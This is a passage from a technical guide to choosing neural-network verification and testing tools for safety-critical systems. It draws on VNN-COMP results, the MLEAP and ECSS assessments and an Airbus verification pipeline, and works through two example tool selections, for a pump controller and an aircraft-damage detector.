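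Choosing a tool separately for each property could help more, since two tools with similar totals may solve different properties. But α,β-CROWN left only 209 of the 3,373 properties without a correct answer, so no portfolio could have improved on it by more than about 6%. The newer result does not refute the Leiden finding, because the tools have changed since 2022 and the α,β-CROWN team had weeks to adapt its settings to these benchmarks. A team with an unfamiliar network and no expert to tune the tool works in conditions closer to those of the Leiden study.

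A portfolio that accepts the first answer will also return a false proof if any of its tools wrongly reports a property as proven before the others finish. Under VNN-COMP's scoring, adding a tool raises the score only if it brings more than 15 new correct answers for each incorrect one. A team that wants to use the proofs as safety evidence should require a higher ratio.

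## How practitioners choose a tool

Competition results show how well verifiers handle networks from outside an engineer's own project. To choose one, the engineer also needs to know whether it can read the project's network and property, whether the company may use it, and whether an assessor will accept the result. Several aviation and space organisations have published assessments that help with these questions, although most compare kinds of method rather than individual tools.

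### MLEAP's comparison of methods

EASA commissioned MLEAP, a research project that ran from May 2022 to May 2024, to find practical ways of meeting the objectives in its concept paper on machine learning. Three organisations did the work: Airbus Protect, a safety consultancy; LNE, the French national testing laboratory; and Numalis, a company that sells a formal verification tool called Saimple. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* divides the ways of assessing a network into three groups:

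- Statistical methods run the network on test data and calculate measures such as accuracy.
- Formal methods prove properties, as verifiers do.
- Empirical methods rely on human judgement, for example in field trials or when experts decide whether an output is acceptable.

The table gives the consortium's main ratings.

| Question | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do small input changes leave the output stable? | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
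| Does the network cope with rare, extreme cases? | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible together with statistical methods |
| Does training still give a similar network if the data change slightly? | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Do the right parts of the input determine the output? | Expert judgement | Not suitable | Suitable together with empirical methods |
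| Can the system reach a forbidden state? | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| How does the method scale? | Needs human work | By sampling | Only around individual inputs |

Two "suitable" entries in the same row can represent very different evidence. To check stability, a statistical method might try a few random changes to each of 10,000 pictures, while a verifier might check every small change to each of 50 pictures.

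The consortium also compares the methods by effort and maturity. Statistical methods are the easiest to set up, and many libraries calculate the measures, but few tools help prepare the data. Most formal tools are still academic, although a few industrial products have appeared. Empirical methods need a working system, and the consortium suggests them for less critical applications. It recommends combining methods, since none covers every question.

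### Tools for judging a data set

Statistical evidence is only as good as the test data. MLEAP defines a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers all the intended operating conditions, and as representative if its main characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs the network will receive in use.

The consortium found more than 80 methods that might help to assess these qualities and selected about 20 for testing. Almost no tools existed specifically for this purpose, and most of the methods were not ready to use. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024) summarises the results:

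| Method | What it does | What the consortium found |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based search | Lists combinations of values with too few examples | Useful for completeness if there are few variables; depends on the threshold for "too few" |
| Principal component analysis | Condenses many measurements into a simple plot | Shows clusters and imbalance, which an expert has to interpret |
| Entropy | Measures how much information each picture contains | Coarse, but a good starting point |
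| Similarity between samples | Compares numerical summaries of recordings | None of four speech summaries captured meaning |
| Cleanlab | Flags probable label errors, outliers and near-duplicates | Useful for classification; needs a mature model and human checks |
| Neuron coverage | Compares the activations that different data produce | Flexible, but needs access to the network's neurons and some engineering |
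| Boundary conditioning | Compares the network's first and second guesses | Worked on handwritten digits, but not on a damage detector |
| Risk-based review | Guides experts through possible sources of bias | Works with any data, but depends heavily on the experts |

The graph-based search is the easiest to turn into a clear requirement. Suppose a team records three things about each photograph of aircraft damage: indoor or outdoor, wing or fuselage, and dent or lightning strike. These give eight combinations, and the tool might report that the data contain no outdoor photographs of lightning strikes on a wing. It cannot report a gap in something the team did not record, such as whether the surface was wet.

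ACAS Xu illustrates why a complete data set may still be unrepresentative. Its training data are complete by construction because they come from tables that list an action for every situation in a fixed grid. But the consortium's plot showed a strong imbalance between the actions, and the situations in the grid may not occur equally often in flight.

Counting the examples of each class is sometimes more informative than using any of these tools, because analysing a few examples can't make up for missing ones. The consortium's data for detecting aircraft damage had 3,659 training pictures of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes, and the test set had only three pictures of lightning strikes. Under the formula for passed tests, (1 − p)ᴺ, a network that recognised all three could still miss up to 63% of lightning strikes at 95% confidence.

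A similarly simple experiment shows whether more pictures of the same kind would help. The consortium removed part of the detector's training data and retrained it. For one class of dents, accuracy stayed stable until 75% of the data was removed, so collecting more such pictures would probably have helped little.

### MLEAP's robustness trials

The consortium also tried formal methods on a small network that detects whether a greyscale image contains a crater. The consortium allowed every pixel to change by one or two grey levels and used zonotopes and polytopes, two kinds of shape, to enclose the values the network could produce. Polytopes usually fit these values more tightly but take more computation. The table shows for how many of the 1,312 images the consortium could prove the network's decision stable.

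| Enclosing shape | One grey level | Two grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 1,129 | 72 |
| Polytopes | 1,212 | 157 |

The consortium asked whether the collapse at two grey levels came from the method or from a real weakness in the network. At least part of it came from the method. Polytopes proved 85 more pictures stable at two levels than zonotopes did, so at least 85 of the pictures that zonotopes left unproved were stable. The cause remains unknown for the 1,155 pictures that neither shape proved stable. The consortium planned to use attacks to look for nearby counterexamples, which would expose at least some of the real weaknesses.

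A trial on heartbeat recordings also showed, unexpectedly, that a verifier can help find labeling errors. Some recordings were much less stable than others of the same class, and one of these had the wrong label. The consortium therefore recommends measuring stability at each training point and checking the labels of the outliers. A team can do this long before it needs any safety evidence.

### The space handbook and ESA's project

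ECSS, the body that writes standards for European space projects, published guidance on testing learned components in November 2024. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) comes closest to listing individual tools in its section on neuron coverage:

- DeepXplore measures neuron coverage in ReLU networks.
- TensorFuzz is particularly good at finding inputs on which a network and its quantised version disagree.
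- DeepEvolution is better than TensorFuzz at finding such disagreements.

These entries would help a team that has to shrink a network for a spacecraft's computer. But they list only strengths, not limits such as DeepXplore's need for several networks. The handbook also treats coverage as an indicator of how effective a test set is, although most studies comparing coverage with faults found only a weak link.

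The handbook gives criteria for formal verification but names no tools. It says a team should formalise its properties, find a technique that suits the problem's complexity, use tools "with good maturity" and deal with scale. The handbook does not explain how to judge maturity. It advises teams to confirm formal results by sampling and to weigh formal verification against a safety cage, which is other software or hardware that monitors the learned component and limits what it can do. A safety cage can be the better choice when unsafe outputs are easy to recognise, such as a command to turn faster than the spacecraft can tolerate.

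The European Space Agency (ESA) is funding a project with Airbus Defence and Space and the Polish company KP Labs to extend this guidance. The project will produce recommendations and a software framework, and apply them to satellite telemetry, camera-based navigation and Earth observation. As of June 2026, ESA's project website had only placeholders for the code and publications. It listed pyNeVer, a verification library, and PUNCC, a library for estimating uncertainty, as related projects, but included no criteria for choosing between tools.

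### Three methods in sequence at Airbus

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail how Airbus engineers combined methods. They wanted to verify networks that predict the stress in parts of an aircraft from the loads on it. Such predictions could let an airline plan maintenance for each aircraft individually, which physics simulations are too slow to support. The engineers tested prototypes with 216 inputs, 81 outputs and two hidden layers of 165 ReLU neurons.

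The property was a form of local robustness. If each load changed by up to 5%, a predicted stress above 10 (in normalised units) could change by at most 5%, and a prediction of 10 or below by at most 1. The allowed change therefore drops from 1 at a prediction of 10 to 0.51 at 10.2, a jump that the structural experts may want to remove.

Airbus had previously checked stability by trying random changes around each test point. This took a lot of computation and still left gaps, because so many inputs could vary. The team replaced it with three steps:

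1. An attack searches for changed loads that break a limit. If it finds some, the test point is settled as violated. If it finds none, the point remains open.
2. CROWN, a linear-bound method, tries to prove the open points. It is fast but can never show that a property is false.
3. A constraint solver works on whatever is left. It can settle any point if it has enough time, but it is slow.

The team ran different combinations on 1,000 test points. The table compares a network trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) with one trained for 500. Running times are scaled so that the solver alone takes 100.

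| Methods | Settled, 2 epochs | Time | Settled, 500 epochs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 442 violated | 4 | 448 violated | 1 |
| CROWN | 554 proven | 1 | 529 proven | 0.3 |
| Solver | All | 100 | All | 100 |
| Attack, then solver | All | 7 | All | 53 |
| CROWN, then solver | All | 100 | All | 76 |
| Attack, CROWN, then solver | All | 6 | All | 29 |

The full sequence gave the same verdicts as the solver alone, and took 6% as long for the 2-epoch network and 29% as long for the 500-epoch network. For the 2-epoch network, the solver spent almost all its time on violated points, so running CROWN first saved no time, while the attack removed those points quickly. For the 500-epoch network, only 23 points reached the solver, but they took 96% of the sequence's total time. A team that could accept 23 unknown results in 1,000 could therefore have skipped the solver.

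The attack found every violation, but the team could confirm this only by running the other two steps. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable networks may need stronger attacks. The attack saved so much time because the network violated its property at about 44% of the points. It would save less on a network that rarely does so.

Airbus used its own open-source library, decomon, to run CROWN and an in-house program based on Gurobi for the last step of its verification sequence. Ducoffe and colleagues expect other tools of the same kinds to work in their place. Before building a similar sequence, a team should check what its verifier already does. NNV, for example, tests samples before it attempts a proof.

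### What engineers find difficult

Engineers at Collins Aerospace list the obstacles they see to using formal methods in Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*:

- The tools do not scale well enough for real systems.
- The user interfaces suit experts in formal methods and take others a long time to learn.
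- Few tools come with a commercial licence or support.
- Engineers have to learn a specification language and work out what counterexamples mean.

The list concerns tools for system models and conventional code, but the LEGO-track robot team had similar trouble with network verifiers. A company may prefer a paid licence if the supplier will answer questions and fix bugs for ten years. This is easy to miss in research comparisons, which tend to treat free software as an advantage.

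Tahat and colleagues used an AI coding assistant to try to reduce the need for specialist skills. They asked it to turn English requirements for an infant incubator's temperature control into formal ones. Without help, it worked for more than 33 minutes and did not finish a block. With reusable rules drawn from worked examples, it completed all the tasks, and a verifier checked the resulting code. The verifier could not check whether the formal requirements meant the same as the English ones, so an engineer still has to compare them.

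Cost also affects the choice of tool. The stated main aim of VALU3S's *V&V methods for SCP evaluation of automated systems* (2021), from a European research project, is to reduce the time and cost of verification. The workshops with Swedish automotive experts that Borg and colleagues reported in 2018 predate the first VNN-COMP, so they provide little evidence about today's verifiers.

### Eight criteria and how to check them

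Published assessments and the problems other teams have had suggest eight criteria. The table lists a check for each one that an engineer can carry out.

| Criterion | Check | Exclude the tool if |
|---|---|---|
| Model support | Load the exported network and compare its outputs with the original's on 1,000 inputs | An operator is missing or the outputs differ noticeably |
| Property support | Write a real requirement in the tool's format and ask a colleague to explain it back | Nobody can express the requirement |
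| Size | Run about 20 properties of realistic size within the project's time limit | Nearly all of them time out |
| Guarantee | Find out whether the tool proves or samples, and give it a property known to be false | The project needs a proof and the tool samples, or it "proves" the false property |
| Maintenance | Look up the last release and the software versions it needs | It will not run for as long as the network keeps changing |
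| Licence | Read the licences of the tool and of every solver it needs | The company cannot obtain one of them |
| Integration effort | Ask an engineer who does not know the tool to install it and run it from a script | The engineer cannot repeat the run on another machine |
| Evidence value | Write the sentence that the result would support in the assurance case | The safety argument does not need that sentence |

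Evidence value is the hardest to judge because a result may concern the wrong version of the network. ESA's *PASSIONS Executive Summary Report* calls for separate evidence about the data, the trained model and the implemented model. According to NASA, converting the trained model into an executable program and integrating that program into the system also each need verification. A proof about an ONNX file therefore supports a claim about the trained model, and the team needs other tools to verify the program on the target processor. If an assessor will have to accept the tool's results, the team should also ask at this stage what qualifying the tool would require.

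It is better to exclude unusable tools first and compare only the rest, because adding up points for the eight criteria can rank an unusable tool above a usable one. A tool that cannot read the network would get no points for model support, but with ten points on each of the other seven criteria it would score 70 and beat a tool with eight points on all eight, which would score 64. Checking licences, maintenance and the type of guarantee takes an hour or two of reading, so a team should do this before installing anything.

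### A five-input ReLU controller

Suppose a company makes a pump controller that uses a small neural network. The network reads five sensors, has two hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and sets the opening of a valve. The engineers have three requirements:

- The valve opening stays between 5% and 95%.
- It is at least 60% whenever the pressure is above a given limit.
- It never falls when the pressure rises and the other readings stay the same.

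All three are easy to write as formulas, and the network has as few inputs as ACAS Xu, so a proof is realistic. The company has no MATLAB licence. Reading the documentation is enough to sort most of the candidates:

| Tool | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | Exclude | It samples and cannot prove a property |
| DNNV, ERAN | Exclude | They need old software, and the company will retrain the network |
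| NNV, CORA | Exclude | They need MATLAB |
| PyRAT | Exclude for now | It is free only for academic research, so the company would have to ask for a licence |
| nnenum | Keep in reserve | It suits ReLU networks but had 58 incorrect results in VNN-COMP 2026 |
| Marabou | Try | It can write proofs that a separate program checks |
| α,β-CROWN | Try | It has active developers and led the last two competitions |

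The engineers should also consider testing every combination of sensor values, as the CERN team did. If each sensor has 50 possible readings, there are 50⁵ = 312.5 million combinations, which would take just under four days to test at CERN's speed of about 950 a second. With 100 readings per sensor it would take four months, although a faster computer or several in parallel could shorten that. Exhaustive tests can run the product's own code, so they also cover rounding and programming errors that a proof about the ONNX file would not cover.

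If exhaustive testing takes too long, the engineers can try both verifiers on their own network, beginning with a property they know is false. For example, if the valve opened to 91% in a recorded test, they can ask each tool to prove that the opening never exceeds 90% over a range that includes that test. The correct verdict is "violated". If a tool reports "proven", either the tool has a bug or there is a mistake in the exported file or the scaled limits, and the engineers have to find the error before they go on. A correct verdict shows much less, because such an obvious violation would not expose the subtler bugs that Zhou and colleagues found.

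Next they run the tools on the three real requirements. The last requirement compares two runs of the network, so they may have to build the joined network for one or both tools. They run every counterexample through the product's code to check whether it is real. They record how many properties each tool settled, how long it ran and how many hours of work it required from people.

If both tools prove all three requirements, Marabou is the better choice for safety evidence because a separate program can check its proofs. If Marabou times out on the joined network, the company could use α,β-CROWN for that requirement and also keep testing the requirement. Speed would hardly matter unless the engineers planned to repeat the proofs after every training run.

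### A camera-based object detector

In the second selection, a hypothetical team has to choose tools for a detector similar to MLEAP's aircraft-damage detector. MLEAP's detector is a good example because the consortium tried several methods on it. It is based on YOLOv5, an object-detection network, and draws boxes around dents and lightning strikes in photographs. The target was to detect more than 95% of the damage.

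No verifier can prove the main requirement, because nobody can define a dent as a formula over pixels. Property support therefore rules verifiers out for this purpose, whatever their speed. Several testing tools drop out as well:

- DeepJanus needs a simple model of what each picture shows, and no such model exists for photographs of aircraft.
- DeepGini ranks pictures by the probabilities of competing classes, but a detector can return many boxes for one picture, so the team would have to adapt the score.
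- Cleanlab's label checks suit classification, though its checks for blur and near-duplicates still work. It flagged 284 of the 3,659 training pictures of dents as blurry.
- Road simulators cannot produce realistic pictures of damaged aircraft skin.

A formal tool may still help with local robustness. The consortium used Saimple to compute limits on the detector's outputs when the picture changes slightly. One output, objectness, estimates whether a box contains an object. Its limits were 0.9296 and 0.9297 for one correctly detected dent, but 0.4477 and 0.4616 for another box. If the system showed only boxes with objectness above 0.45, the small change might make the second box disappear. The size of the permitted change matters as much as the width of these limits, so the team should choose a change that a real camera could produce.

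Whether a verifier supports a model can depend on the model's activation function. The consortium tried the detector with two: SiLU, a smooth curve, and leaky ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces. More verifiers can handle straight pieces, so a team that wants formal results should consider leaky ReLU before training. Changing the function afterwards would mean training and testing a new network.

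The team can also make the proof easier by letting only the overall brightness change. A small extra layer adds the same number b to every pixel, and b becomes the only input. The network stays as large as before, and the proof covers only changes in brightness, but inspectors do take photographs in different light.

Tests with altered pictures can cover more kinds of change. The consortium blurred pictures and varied their brightness, and found that detection dropped sharply for one class of dents but held up better for another. The team should have people check a sample of the altered pictures, because a dent that nobody can see any more is not a fair test.

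A small trial could use 50 pictures and take about a week. The team would run the blur and brightness tests, compute formal limits for brightness on the same pictures, and search for missing combinations of damage, surface and light. If the formal limits are too wide to decide whether any box stays above the threshold, the team can drop the formal tool without losing anything it needs for the main requirement.

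The main evidence has to come from new, labelled photographs. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses less than 5% of the damage, the team needs about 60 independent examples without a miss, and more if the detector misses any. It needs that many for each kind of damage the claim covers. MLEAP's three test pictures of lightning strikes are far too few, so the team should pay for more photographs before buying another tool.

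For a detector in a moving car, the team would add some physical tests and tests in at least two simulators, because a missed object affects where the car goes next. The team would also have to consider a safety cage, such as a separate distance sensor that triggers the brakes.

### How quickly such tables go out of date

A table of tools can be out of date within a year; the VNN-COMP ranking changed between 2025 and 2026. In November 2024, the ECSS handbook described verification as difficult for any non-trivial network, even a shallow one. That warning is now too broad, because VNN-COMP 2026 included proofs for VGG-16, though only for selected properties.

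Statements about methods stay accurate longer than statements about particular tools, because faster computers do not remove the difference between testing samples and proving a property. Most of MLEAP's comparison should stay valid for years, apart from its remarks on scale and on how many industrial products exist. The eight criteria will also outlast the entries for any particular tool.

A team can limit the damage by recording the date and version for every entry and keeping the trial as a script, which lets it repeat the trial on a new release in a few hours. It should repeat the trial when it changes the network's architecture, when a candidate tool has a major release, and before it commits to qualifying a tool.

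The entries also depend on who wrote them. Numalis was selling a formal verification tool when it presented MLEAP's work on robustness, and the Airbus team tested its own library. ESA's *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook*, a presentation about the ECSS handbook, lists MathWorks, which sells verification software, in the working group. People who know these tools well often work for the companies that make them, so excluding them would remove much of the expertise. MLEAP's crater results were also unfavourable to formal methods, since the better method proved only 12% of the pictures stable at two grey levels.

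A more basic weakness of the MLEAP summary is that its ratings depend partly on wording. Empirical methods have "moderate suitability for each property" in the text, but the table beside it lists them as unsuitable for reachability and for the stability of training. The consortium labels the table an a priori assessment, so its ratings are expert opinions rather than trial results.

Replacing adjectives with checks removes much of this disagreement. Two engineers may argue about whether a tool is mature, but if they use the same version and file, they should agree on whether it loads the network. Integration effort will still vary with experience. The LEGO-track robot team, for example, probably ruled out α,β-CROWN because of its interface, not its method of proof. Before excluding a strong candidate, an engineer should save the exact command and error message and ask the tool's developers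 whether a workaround exists.
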